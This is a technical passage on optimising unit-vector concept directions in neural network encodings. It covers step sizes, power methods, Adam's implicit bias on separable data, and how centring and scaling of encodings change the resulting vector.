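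The bracket is negative when v·g is negative and η is greater than 1/|v·g|. The new vector then lands in the hemisphere opposite v, which can make the search fail. Suppose we want the direction in which the encodings vary least, and their variance is 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second. If J is minus half the variance along v, the gradient at (a, b) is (−a, −3b). With η = 1, the shortcut takes (a, b) to (0, −2b), so almost every start lands on the second axis, the direction of greatest variance, and then changes sign at each step. With η = 0.25, it takes (a, b) to (0.75a, 0.25b), so the vector approaches the first axis, which is the correct answer.

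This can't happen with the squared projection or the squared max-sliced distance. Doubling v quadruples both objectives, so v·g = 2J, and J is never negative. For these objectives, the shortcut therefore always takes a shorter step than the tangent version with the same η.

### How large can the step be?

We can answer this exactly for the linear objective v·m, where m is the mean difference. The tangent gradient lies in the plane that contains v and m, so v never leaves that plane, even in a space of several thousand dimensions. It is enough to follow the angle θ between v and m. The tangent gradient has length |m| sin θ, so if we write k for η|m|, one tangent step changes the angle to

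θ′ = θ − arctan(k sin θ).

When θ is small, this is close to (1 − k)θ. If k is below 1, the vector approaches m from one side. If k is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots m but lands closer than before. If k is above 2, each step overshoots m and lands further away, so the vector can't converge to m.

The overshoot doesn't grow without limit. It stabilises at the angle where one step takes the vector from θ to −θ, which satisfies

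cos θ = (1 + √(1 + 2k²)) / (2k).

For k = 4 this gives 32.5 degrees, so the vector ends up jumping between 32.5 degrees on one side of m and 32.5 degrees on the other. However large k is, the angle stays below 45 degrees.

The shortcut behaves differently. The vector v + ηm reaches a distance of cos θ + k along m, in units where v has length 1, and sin θ across it. Therefore

tan θ′ = sin θ / (cos θ + k).

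Close to m, each step of the shortcut divides the angle to m by about 1 + k, so the ascent converges for every positive k, and faster for larger k. This is because the shortcut there amounts to a tangent step of size k/(1 + k) instead of k, which is always below 1.

The table follows both versions from the same start, 53.1 degrees away from m. A minus sign means that the vector has passed m.

| Version | k | After 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
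|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 0.5 | 31.3° | 16.8° | 8.6° | 0.07° |
| Shortcut | 0.5 | 36.0° | 24.2° | 16.2° | 0.95° |
| Tangent | 1 | 14.5° | 0.4° | 0.0° | 0.0° |
| Shortcut | 1 | 26.6° | 13.3° | 6.6° | 0.05° |
| Tangent | 4 | −19.5° | 33.7° | −32.1° | 32.5° |
| Shortcut | 4 | 9.9° | 2.0° | 0.4° | 0.0° |

The oscillation at k = 4 is easy to miss in a plot of the objective. For the striped photographs |m| is 5, so k = 4 means a step size of 0.8. The two ends of the jump are equally far from m, so the gap is 4.2 at both. The plot would therefore level off at 4.2 and look like convergence, although the maximum is 5. The oscillation shows up in the ratio ‖t‖/‖g‖, which stays at 0.54.

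The limit on the step size also depends on the length of m. For the photographs, k stays below 2 if η is below 0.4. In a layer where m has length 50, η has to be below 0.04. A step size that works in one layer may oscillate in another, so it makes sense to choose k and compute η from it. Near a peak of another smooth objective, the limit on η is 2 divided by the objective's sharpest curvature along the sphere.

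### Convex objectives need no step size

As the step size η grows, the shortcut's new vector approaches the normalised gradient g/‖g‖. We could replace v with g/‖g‖ directly, which leaves no step size to choose. For the linear objective, this gives the mean difference in one step.

The same update works for every convex objective, as Journée, Nesterov and colleagues (2008) show in *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis*. The graph of a convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so for any vector u,

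J(u) ≥ J(v) + g·(u − v).

Among unit vectors, the right-hand side is largest at u = g/‖g‖, where it equals J(v) + ‖g‖ − g·v. Since g·v can't be greater than ‖g‖, moving to this u never lowers J. The difference ‖g‖ − g·v is zero only when v already points along g. Journée and colleagues show that the smallest value of this difference over the first n steps is at most 1/n of the gap between J's maximum and its starting value.

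For the squared projection v·Mv, which is convex, the update becomes v → Mv/‖Mv‖. This is the power method, a classical way to compute the top eigenvector of M. For the three pairs with differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10), M stretches the second axis 50 times as much as the first. A vector that starts at 45 degrees from the first axis moves to 88.9 degrees after one step and 89.98 after two, which is nearly the top eigenvector at 90 degrees.

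Journée and colleagues used the method for sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a direction of high variance with only a few non-zero entries. In their tests on random data and breast cancer gene-expression data, it often finished before some competing algorithms had finished setting up.

The guarantee covers only the rise in J. Journée and colleagues point out that the search is not guaranteed in general to reach even a local maximum, and that it stays at a local minimum if it starts there. In the example of the three pairs, the squared projection is smallest at (1, 0), and the power method never leaves that point because M only rescales it. A random start almost certainly avoids this problem.

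#### Shifting an objective

If the objective isn't convex, adding ½ω‖v‖² with a large enough ω can sometimes make it convex. This term is constant on the sphere, so the maximisers don't change. Journée and colleagues use it for quadratic objectives, where the result is known as the shifted power method. The term adds ωv to the gradient g, and normalising g + ωv gives the same direction as normalising v + g/ω, which is the shortcut with step size 1/ω.

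The shortcut therefore never lowers a convex objective, whatever the step size. The tangent version can, as its jumps at k = 4 show for a linear objective, which is convex. The same argument gives a safe step size for an objective that isn't convex. In the search for the direction of least variance, for example, the objective becomes convex once ω reaches 3, so a step size of 1/3 or less can't lower it.

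The squared max-sliced distance is not convex, so a gradient step is not guaranteed to increase it. A step may increase the average squared gap for the old pairs and still lower the distance, because sorting again gives the pairing with the smallest average squared gap. A search for the max-sliced direction should therefore check that the distance has risen after each step, and reduce the step if it hasn't.

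### When does the search reach the right vector?

Until recently, results on this question mostly covered particular problems. Wang, Zarifis and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Efficient Optimization on the Euclidean Sphere*, propose a single condition, which they call Riemannian gradient alignment. ("Riemannian gradient" is the usual mathematical name for the tangent gradient.) If v* is the vector we want to reach and θ is its angle to v, the condition for an ascent is

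t·v* ≥ μ (sin θ)ʳ ‖t‖,

where μ is a positive number and r is at least 1. The tangent gradient also has to be non-zero everywhere except at v*.

The condition is easier to read as a statement about headings. The shortest route from v to v* leaves v in some tangent direction, and the tangent gradient makes an angle φ with it. Because t·v* equals ‖t‖ sin θ cos φ, the condition says that

cos φ ≥ μ (sin θ)ʳ⁻¹.

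When r = 1, the gradient always stays within a fixed angle of the shortest route to v*. If μ = 1 too, as with the linear objective, the gradient points exactly along that route. When r = 2, the gradient may be almost perpendicular to the route once v is close to v*, so progress slows near the end.

The length of the gradient doesn't matter, and J needn't be convex or smooth. The direction t doesn't have to be the gradient of any function. Wang and colleagues mention a learning problem in which the true gradient can point away from the target, so a different tangent direction works better.

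#### Why the steps have to shrink

Let s be the length of a tangent step, so that w = v + s t/‖t‖. This point lies outside the sphere, and renormalising it can't increase its distance from v*. Multiplying out the square, and using the fact that t is perpendicular to v, we get

‖v′ − v*‖² ≤ ‖v − v*‖² + s² − 2s (t·v*)/‖t‖.

Under the alignment condition, the vector is guaranteed to get closer whenever s is less than 2μ(sin θ)ʳ. For the linear objective, μ and r are both 1 and s is k sin θ, so the bound becomes k < 2, the same threshold as before.

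In general we don't know θ, since it is the angle between v and the vector we are looking for. A fixed step s would be too large once v was close to that vector. With a smooth objective, the tangent gradient shrinks near the peak, which shortens the steps. But with an objective such as the smallest projection, the tangent gradient doesn't shrink this way, because the gradient is the difference vector of whichever pair currently has the smallest projection.

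Wang and colleagues therefore fix the length of the steps in advance. For r = 1, with a starting angle of at most θ₀ and θ₀ below 90 degrees, step number n has length

sₙ = μ sin(θ₀/2) (1 − μ²/8)ⁿ,

counting from n = 0. They prove that after n steps

sin(θ/2) ≤ sin(θ₀/2) exp(−μ²n/8).

The error bound falls by a constant factor at each step, which is called linear convergence. From a start just under 90 degrees away, 36 steps guarantee an error below 1 degree if μ = 1, but the same guarantee takes about 3,500 steps if μ = 0.1.

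For r above 1, the bound falls only as n to the power −1/(2r − 2). With r = 2 that is 1/√n, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. Wang and colleagues prove that a form of sparse principal component analysis that penalizes the absolute values of the entries satisfies the condition near its target with r = 2, but with no smaller r.

The schedule requires values for μ and r, which an analyst with a new objective won't have. Too small a μ is safe but slow, so Wang and colleagues suggest trying μ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. They leave open whether a schedule could be as fast without either value.

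#### The eigenvalue gap

For the squared projection, we can write μ in terms of the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d of M. If λ₁ is greater than λ₂, Wang and colleagues' result gives r = 1 and

μ = α √((λ₁ − λ₂)/(λ₁ − λ_d)),

where α is the cosine between the starting vector and the top eigenvector, with the sign chosen to make it positive. The number of steps grows as 1/μ². If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 9.9 and the smallest is 0, the fraction is 0.01, and the bound is a hundred times what it would be if only the first eigenvalue stood out. The search is slow here because the data contain two directions that are almost equally good.

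The bound depends on α, which makes it very loose for a random start in a large layer. With 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. If the top two eigenvalues are 2 and 1 and the smallest is 0, the bound guarantees an error below 1 degree only after about 290,000 steps. The power method reaches that accuracy in 12 steps, because each step at least halves the rest of the vector relative to its component along the top eigenvector. I would use the theory to learn what slows a search down, but I wouldn't rely on it to predict how long the search will take.

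#### Starting from both v and −v

If the condition holds everywhere within 90 degrees of v*, almost any starting vector v works, as long as the search is run from both v and −v and the better result is kept. One of the two lies within 90 degrees of v* unless v is exactly perpendicular to v*, which has probability zero for a random draw. If the condition holds only in a smaller cap around v*, the search has to start inside that cap. Wang and colleagues prove that their step sizes then keep the vector there.

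They show that the condition holds on the whole hemisphere, with μ = 1, for a problem close to computing a concept activation vector. In that problem, a hyperplane through the origin determines which inputs are examples, and the search trains a linear classifier with a standard loss, such as the logistic loss. The result assumes unlimited data from a normal distribution centred on the origin with the same variance in every direction. Encodings in a real network are not centred on the origin, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

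Starting a second run from the opposite point doesn't help with the max-sliced distance. This objective has the same value at v and −v, so the second run mirrors the first, and if the first ends at a local maximum that isn't the global one, the second does too. Several independent random starts are a better use of the computing time.

### Momentum and Adam on the sphere

Adam is the standard optimiser in most neural network software. It replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, which smooths out noise. It also divides each entry of that average by the typical recent size of that entry in the gradient, so each entry gets its own step size. Both the momentum and the per-entry step sizes need changes on the sphere.

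Momentum built up at the old position is perpendicular to the old v but usually not to the new one. *Variational Bayes on Manifolds* (2019) describes the simplest remedy, which is to remove the momentum's component along the new v, as we do with the gradient. A more exact method, parallel transport, rotates the momentum along the path and preserves its length. The result depends on the path because the sphere is curved. For example, if we carry an arrow from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole, without turning the arrow relative to the surface, it comes back rotated by 90 degrees.

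For this reason, *Adaptive and Momentum Methods on Manifolds Through Trivializations* (2020) distinguishes two versions of momentum. One carries the running average from each position to the next. The other carries every past gradient directly to the current position, so it must store them all. The two versions give the same result when the path is a single arc, as it is for the linear objective with small steps.

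Separate step sizes for each entry are harder to keep, because dividing the entries of a tangent vector by different numbers generally tilts it out of the tangent plane. Bécigneul and Ganea (2018), in *Riemannian Adaptive Optimization Methods*, add the more basic objection that a curved surface has no natural coordinate axes to define the separate step sizes. Carrying a set of axes along with the vector doesn't help, since the axes rotate in a way that depends on the path. Bécigneul and Ganea instead use one number for the whole vector, a running average of the squared length of the tangent gradient.

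*Polaris*, a system that represents the categories of a hierarchy as unit vectors, uses this version of Adam. As Mishra, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Polaris*, each step computes the tangent gradient t and updates two averages:

p ← β₁ p + (1 − β₁) t

q ← β₂ q + (1 − β₂) ‖t‖².

Here p is the momentum, which is first moved to the current position, and β₁ and β₂ are numbers below 1 that set how quickly old gradients fade. Both averages are corrected for starting at zero, and the vector then moves a distance of η‖p‖/√q in the direction of p. It travels along a great circle, so it stays on the sphere without renormalisation. Moving a distance s in a unit tangent direction u takes v to v cos s + u sin s. This turns the vector by exactly s, while a tangent step followed by renormalisation turns it by arctan s. At s = 0.1 the difference is 0.02 degrees.

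Bécigneul and Ganea tested their methods by embedding a large dictionary hierarchy in a curved space, where they converged faster and reached a lower training loss than versions without adaptive step sizes. That task involves many vectors, each with its own q, whereas a single concept direction has only one q, which just rescales the step size. This rescaling is still useful because multiplying the objective by a constant multiplies ‖p‖ and √q equally, so the same η suits layers with long and short mean differences. Running ordinary Adam and renormalising afterwards is a different algorithm, since it keeps a separate step size for each entry, which can change the direction the search settles on.

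## When do the step size, the optimiser and the stopping point change the answer?

When the objective has a single maximum, the step size, optimiser and stopping point usually affect only how fast the search runs and how close it gets to the maximum. With several maxima, the starting point and step size determine which one the search reaches. If an analyst trains a linear classifier on separable data without limiting the vector's length, there may be no maximum at any finite length. The vector then keeps growing and turning as long as training continues, so its direction depends on when training stops.

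### One maximum

The gap between the two averages has only one maximum on the sphere, the direction of the mean difference. An ascent that stops only where the tangent gradient is zero will reach it from almost any starting point, provided the steps are small enough not to oscillate. If we stop the ascent early, the vector is still tilted towards the starting point.

Ordinary Adam followed by renormalisation is an exception, because it keeps a separate step size for each entry. For the striped photographs, the gradient is (3, 4) at every step, so dividing each entry by its typical size gives (1, 1). Repeatedly adding a multiple of (1, 1) and renormalising turns the vector to 45 degrees, although the maximum is at 53.1 degrees.

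The error is larger in a layer with thousands of units, where the search ends at a vector that keeps only the signs of the mean difference's entries. If those entries are normally distributed around zero, this vector is about 37 degrees from the mean difference. A smaller step size doesn't reduce the error, because the end point doesn't depend on it. Giving Adam the tangent gradient, which is zero at the maximum, does reduce the error. Dividing the vector by its length inside the objective has the same effect.

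### Several maxima

For the two clouds that differ only in spread, the max-sliced distance has its highest peak on the first axis and a lower one on the second. If we climb the squared distance from a start 65 degrees from the first axis, a step size of 0.5 leads the search to settle on the second axis. With a step size of 6, the first step turns the vector by 56 degrees, past the lower peak, and smaller steps from there lead to the first axis.

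The large step helped only by luck. If we start at 15 degrees, close to the right answer, a step size of 6 moves the vector across the first axis to a point 62 degrees beyond it. Smaller steps from there lead to the lower peak. Two analysts with the same data and objective could therefore report perpendicular vectors.

### No maximum at a finite length

Logistic regression is a common way to train the linear classifier behind a concept activation vector. For a paired difference d, its loss is log(1 + e^(−w·d)), where the vector w can have any length. If w has a positive dot product with every difference, doubling w lowers every term, so no finite w minimises the loss. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) contrasts this with strongly convex losses, for which gradient descent converges to a unique finite vector. With concept data, the logistic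 loss usually has no finite minimiser because, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out, groups with far fewer points than dimensions are separable with high probability.

The direction changes during training because the weights of the differences change. In each gradient step, a difference d has weight 1/(1 + e^(w·d)). At w = 0 every weight is one half, so the first step points along the sum of the differences, which is the direction of the mean difference. As w grows, the weights of the well-separated differences shrink exponentially, until only the worst-separated ones, which determine the maximum-margin direction, have any influence.

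The three differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10) show the whole path. We can follow it exactly under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time here is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If w = (a, b) starts at zero and the loss is the sum over the three differences, then at time t

a + eᵃ = 2t + 1 and 10b + e¹⁰ᵇ = 100t + 1.

| Time | Loss | Length of w | Angle of w | Angle of the best vector of that length |
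|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 2.08 | near 0 | 78.7° | 78.7° |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.24 | 65.9° | 53.8° |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 30.0° | 23.3° |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2.98 | 13.4° | 11.9° |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5.36 | 9.9° | 9.4° |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10.0 | 7.9° | 7.8° |
| Without end | towards 0 | no limit | towards 5.7° | towards 5.7° |

The direction w moves from the mean difference to the maximum-margin direction. All three differences have positive dot products with w from the start, so accuracy is 100 per cent throughout and we can't use it to locate w on this path. By time 1, the long difference has a weight of 0.01 and each short one 0.31, which is why w has already turned so far.

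#### How slowly the direction settles

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this happens on every separable data set. The vector grows like log t times a fixed vector in the maximum-margin direction, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets. In our example the vector is approximately

(1, 0.1) log t + (0.69, 0.46).

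The first part points at 5.7 degrees and the remainder at about 34. The remainder never shrinks, but the first part grows logarithmically, so the error in the direction falls as 1/log t. In this example, the direction comes within one degree of its limit at a time of about two billion. For these three differences, the theorem covers constant step sizes below 0.08, so getting that close would take at least 26 billion steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the vector while slowly rotating it.

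In practice, plain gradient descent stops partway along the path to the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues report that a later method, which normalises the gradient, converges much faster for the exponential loss, and that the limit is no longer the maximum-margin direction if the loss's tail falls only polynomially. An analyst who wants the maximum-margin direction is better off using a support vector machine solver.

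Analysts often stop when the loss on held-out data begins to rise, which can end training while the error rate is still falling. Soudry and colleagues prove that this loss eventually rises whenever the maximum-margin vector misclassifies even one held-out input. The vector grows longer during training, which makes the classifier more confident about its mistakes as well as its correct answers. In their experiment with an image classifier, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. They recommend watching the error rate instead of the loss.

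#### The starting point

The limit doesn't depend on where the search starts, or on the step size if it is small enough, as *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) also notes. The result of a finite run does depend on the start, because every gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the encodings, so plain gradient descent never changes the part of the starting vector perpendicular to all of them. With 60 encodings in 4,096 dimensions, that part is nearly all of a random starting vector.

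The standard linear layer in PyTorch, a widely used software library, starts from a random weight vector of length about 0.58. If training then adds a vector of length 2 along the encodings, the random start still tilts the result about 16 degrees away from that vector, in a direction unrelated to the concept. Starting from zero avoids this tilt and has no drawback.

#### Group sizes and the intercept

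For unpaired encodings, the first step from zero follows the mean difference only if the two groups are the same size. If three striped photographs average (4, 4) and nine others average (1, 0), the mean difference is (3, 4), which is 53 degrees from the first axis. The first step instead points along 3 × (4, 4) − 9 × (1, 0) = (3, 12), at 76 degrees. Balancing the groups corrects this.

A classifier usually has an intercept, a constant added to every score, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. No line through the origin separates the striped photographs from the three others. A logistic classifier without an intercept therefore has a finite best vector, at 103 degrees, far from the mean difference (53 degrees) and the maximum-margin direction (45 degrees). If we first subtract the overall average from every encoding, a line through the origin can separate the groups, and the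 vector's direction approaches 45 degrees as training continues.

Many programs implement the intercept by adding an entry equal to 1 to every encoding. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then keeps the intercept small as well as the vector, so its limit is not quite the standard maximum-margin direction.

### Length instead of training time

We can remove the dependence on time by fixing the length of w at R and minimising the logistic loss over its direction. When R is close to zero, the loss is almost linear in w, so the best direction is the mean difference. When R is very large, the worst-separated difference accounts for nearly all of the loss, and the best direction is close to the maximum margin direction. For the three differences, the best angle is 78.1 degrees at R = 0.01, 22.0 at R = 1 and 5.9 at R = 100.

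The last two columns of the table compare this with gradient flow. The path from zero passes near the best vector of each length. The two columns differ most early in training, by 12 degrees, and converge later.

Fixing the length at 1, as on the unit sphere, sets R to 1, and the effect of that choice depends on the scale of the encodings. The loss depends only on the dot products R v·d, where v is the unit vector, so multiplying every encoding by 100 has the same effect as raising R from 1 to 100. In our example, this moves the best unit vector from 22.0 to 5.9 degrees, although the concept hasn't changed. An analyst who runs gradient ascent on a logistic objective over the unit sphere has therefore chosen a direction between the mean difference and the maximum margin, perhaps without noticing.

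When the length is free, multiplying every encoding by c makes gradient flow reach each direction c² times sooner. A run that ends at 30 degrees with the original encodings ends at about 10 degrees with encodings ten times as long.

Real models differ by much more than a factor of ten. Sadeghi and Becker give the average variance per dimension within a class as about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. If the differences between classes scale in the same way, a given training time in Gemma is equivalent to at least 400,000 times that training time in LLaMA. Copying a step size and a number of steps from one model to the other makes little sense without rescaling the encodings.

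### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls w back towards zero at each step. The penalised loss has a single finite minimum, so in principle the result depends on λ, not on the starting point or the stopping time. The vector at that minimum also has the lowest unpenalised loss of any vector of its length, so changing λ is another way of changing R. For our three differences, the angle is 76.1 degrees at λ = 100, 26.5 at λ = 1 and 8.3 at λ = 0.0001.

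Soudry and colleagues describe an earlier result by Rosset and others that the penalised direction approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty weight λ goes to zero. With a fixed positive λ, the two directions generally differ.

The penalty makes the stopping time irrelevant only if the search runs long enough for the penalty to take effect. In plain gradient descent, weight decay takes a time of about 1/λ to act. With λ = 0.0001, it has shortened the vector by less than 1 per cent at time 100, so a run that stops then is still partway along its path, much as it would be without the penalty.

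### Adam and the largest entry

Soudry and colleagues also trained a classifier with Adam on a small data set. After two million passes, it had separated the groups perfectly but had not converged to the maximum-margin direction. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) found that Adam maximises the smallest dot product relative to the largest entry of w, rather than relative to the length of w as gradient descent does. They call this the ℓ∞-margin, also known as the max-norm margin.

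This happens because Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its recent size, the same division that produced the 45-degree error on the sphere. Little more than the sign remains, so every entry of w moves by about the same amount per step. There is then no penalty for using more units, as long as none of their entries exceeds the largest one. The resulting vectors tend to be spread over many units, which could matter for a concept that only a few units represent.

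For the three differences, every vector (1, b) with b between 0.1 and 1 has the largest possible max-norm margin, so the theorem allows any angle from 5.7 to 45 degrees. If every step used only the signs of the gradient, the vector would be at 45 degrees after every step. Adam moves away from 45 degrees because the gradient of the second entry shrinks much faster than its running average does. But Adam's first step from zero is still at 45 degrees, while the mean difference is at 78.7 degrees, so stopping Adam very early doesn't give the mean difference.

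#### The stability constant

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues leaves out ε, a small constant that software adds to Adam's denominator to avoid dividing by zero (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). They discuss an earlier proof that, with any positive ε, Adam eventually converges to the same direction as gradient descent. This happens because the gradients become so small that ε dominates the denominator, and the division no longer changes their proportions.

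The two results are compatible because they describe different stages of the same run. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50 random points in 50 dimensions for a million steps, and Adam approached the max-norm margin both with and without ε. They chose the data set from ten candidates because its two margins differed most in direction, so the contrast is larger than it would be for a typical data set.

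Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how many steps Adam needs when the step size shrinks as a power of the step number. If the step size falls as one over the square root of the step number, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows only as the square of log(1/ε). But w is already long by then and turns slowly, so the number of steps needed to reach a given Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε. If the step size falls as one over the step number, reaching that margin takes exponentially many steps.

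The experiments used eight synthetic data sets, each with 64 points in 128 dimensions. For the smallest ε, the updates differed from scaled gradients by about 6 per cent when measured, but 83 per cent of the gap between the two margins remained. For a concept vector trained for a few thousand steps, the max-norm result is probably the more relevant limit.

#### Small batches

Both papers assume that Adam uses all the data at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that using one point per step can change the direction Adam finds. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, per-sample Adam moved away from the max-norm direction and ended closer to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction.

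The cause is the denominator, which now averages the squares of the gradients of single points. Two large gradients with opposite signs cancel in the full gradient but not in this average. Baek and colleagues prove that single-point Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction when all entries of each data point have the same absolute value. In general, the direction it converges to depends on the data. Plain gradient descent converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction for any batch size.

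### Published settings and measurements

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, report unusually fully how they train classifier-based concept vectors. They normalise and centre the encodings, balance the two groups, and train a linear classifier without an intercept on the logistic loss. They use Adam with batches of 32, a weight decay of 0.0001, and a step size that starts at 0.01 and halves every 10 epochs (passes through the data). Training stops after 100 epochs, or earlier if 15 epochs pass without enough improvement.

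None of the limits above describes the direction this recipe reaches. Because of the halving, the step sizes over 100 epochs add up to only about 20 epochs at the initial rate, and half of that total falls in the first ten. The limit theorems for Adam require the sum of the step sizes to grow without bound, but here it stays finite however long training continues. Batches of 32 also lie between the full-data and single-point cases that the theory covers. The result is presumably a reasonable separating direction, but where it lies between the mean difference and either margin depends on the schedule and the number of batches per epoch.

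Sadeghi and Becker compute every direction from a formula, so the step size, optimiser and stopping point don't affect their answers. They note that a logistic classifier trained on few examples would tend towards the maximum-margin solution as its penalty shrinks to zero, so their results don't automatically apply to trained probes.

The closest thing to a measured comparison is in Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), *From Hope to Safety*. They added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs or extra brightness on X-rays of hands, and recorded how the encodings changed. They took the average change as the true direction. They then estimated the direction from labelled images in five ways: a support vector machine, ridge regression, lasso regression, logistic regression, and a "signal" vector computed from the covariance between encodings and labels. In the VGG-16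 network, the signal vector had a cosine of over 0.9 with the true direction on all three data sets, while the other four stayed below 0.6. Two other networks gave similar results.

For yes-or-no labels, that covariance is a multiple of the mean difference, so the experiment compares the start of the gradient-ascent path with vectors from fully solved optimisation problems. The gap is large enough to take seriously, though it somewhat overstates the mean difference's advantage because the true direction is itself an average of differences between encodings.

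These methods, which Dreyer and colleagues call "optimizers", differ in their objectives, not in their step sizes or stopping points. They tried penalties from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ for the regression methods. Ridge regression approaches the mean difference as its penalty grows, so its low score depends partly on the penalty they selected.

No published experiment seems to vary the step size, optimiser or stopping point for a single concept and objective and report how far the direction turns. The path from the mean difference to the maximum margin and the effect of the encodings' scale both follow from theory, and the experiments on Adam used synthetic data. Measuring the turn would only require saving w at several points during training and computing its angle to the mean difference each time.

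## How do centring, scaling and whitening change the vector?

Papers on concept vectors use "normalising" for several operations. Dividing the finished vector by its length doesn't change its direction. The other operations act on the encodings before the search, so they can change which direction is best.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Normalising the vector | v/‖v‖ |
| Centring | x − c, where c is the average encoding |
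| Per-example scaling | x/‖x‖ for an encoding, or d/‖d‖ for a paired difference |
| Standardisation | x − c, with each entry divided by the standard deviation of its unit |
| Whitening | x − c, rotated and rescaled to have a variance of 1 in every direction |

### Centring

Centring subtracts the same amount, v·c, from every projection onto v, so it doesn't change which v maximises an objective that depends only on differences between projections. Such objectives include the mean difference, the maximum margin and the max-sliced distance. Centring also doesn't affect anything we compute from paired differences, because subtracting one encoding from another cancels c. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) makes this point about its own steering vectors, which are mean differences.

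Cosines and squared projections of the encodings themselves depend on where the origin is. If we add 100 to the first unit's output for all six photographs in the striped example, the encodings move relative to the origin, but the differences between them stay the same.

| Objective | Original encodings | 100 added to the first unit | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 53.1° | 53.1° | 53.1° |
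| Cosine with the encodings | 83.1° | 91.1° | 51.9° |
| Squared projection of the encodings | 44.0° | 1.1° | 55.3° |

When the encodings share a large component, scaling them to length 1 puts them all close to the same point on the sphere, and the small differences between them are almost perpendicular to that component. The cosine objective then gives roughly the mean difference without its part along the shared component. How far this turns the vector depends on the concept. For example, if the mean difference has a cosine of 0.3 with the shared component, the vector turns by 17 degrees.

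The squared projection fails differently, because it is now largest along the shared component. After centring, the direction that maximises it is close to the mean difference, but only because stripes account for most of the variation in these six photographs. In a more varied set, the direction of greatest variance could represent something other than stripes.

Shared components of this size are common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the encodings of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a language model. In the last layer of GPT-2, the centre of these averages is 379 units from the origin, while a typical average is 115 units from the centre. If the deviations from the centre were perpendicular to it and to each other, two such averages would have a cosine of about 0.92, regardless of what the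 tokens meant. In Gemma-2, the corresponding distances are 424 and 281 in the last layer, but 25 and 78 at the input, so the severity of the problem can vary between layers.

Part of the offset comes from a few units whose outputs are 10 to 100 times the median. The same paper finds 10 such units among GPT-2's 768 and 53 among the 5,120 in a Qwen model. They can dominate the length of an encoding, but their values hardly change from token to token, so centring removes most of their effect.

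In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between the centres of clusters of encodings from 0.36 to 0.002 in a small language model and from 0.30 to −0.001 in an image model. The paper warns that the shared component can make a method look stable by making its vectors look alike. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* subtracted the midpoint between the text and image averages, which leaves each kind of encoding slightly off centre. As a result, the average cosine between text encodings in one model fell only from 0.75 to 0.17. The average cosine between a text encoding and an image encoding became −0.17.

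*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) builds a steering vector from examples alone. It averages the activations on the examples and subtracts the average activation on other text, which cancels the shared component. The result is a mean difference that uses general text as the non-examples.

#### Centre first, then scale

If we scale the striped photographs to length 1 and then centre them, the mean difference is still at 83.1 degrees, because subtracting the same vector from both groups doesn't change the difference between their means. Centring first and then scaling gives 51.9 degrees. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows a similar effect for the vectors that a language model uses to score possible next tokens. The paper took the dot product of each vector with a fixed bias vector, before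 and after scaling to length 1. The two sets of dot products were nearly uncorrelated without centring, but strongly correlated when centring came first.

By contrast, an analyst who wants the squared-projection objective on paired differences should turn centring off. Standard PCA software subtracts the average of its inputs, which for paired differences is the mean difference we want to find. When the striped photographs are paired in the table's order, every difference is (3, 4), so the subtraction leaves only zeros. For the three differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10), the software returns the direction of the line through (1, 0) and (0, 10), at 95.7 degrees. This direction describes how the differences vary from pair to pair.

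### Scaling each difference to length 1

Scaling the same three differences gives (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes the result of three objectives substantially.

| Objective | Original differences | Each scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of projections | 78.7° | 26.6° |
| Sum of squared projections | 90° | 0° |
| Smallest projection | 5.7° | 45° |

The vectors from the first two objectives move towards the two pairs that agree, while the maximum-margin vector moves towards the third pair. After scaling, each projection is a cosine, and the maximum-margin vector must lie halfway between the two directions to maximise the smallest cosine.

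Scaling helps when the length of a difference reflects something unrelated to the concept, such as how unusual a sentence is. It does harm when a difference is short because the network hardly distinguishes the two inputs. Suppose we add a fourth pair with the difference (0, −0.01), which may be noise. The unscaled sum stays at 78.7 degrees, but the scaled sum moves from 26.6 to 0 degrees, because the fourth difference is now as long as the third and cancels it. Pairs with much shorter differences than the rest are therefore worth checking before scaling, to see whether they show the concept at all.

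### SAND

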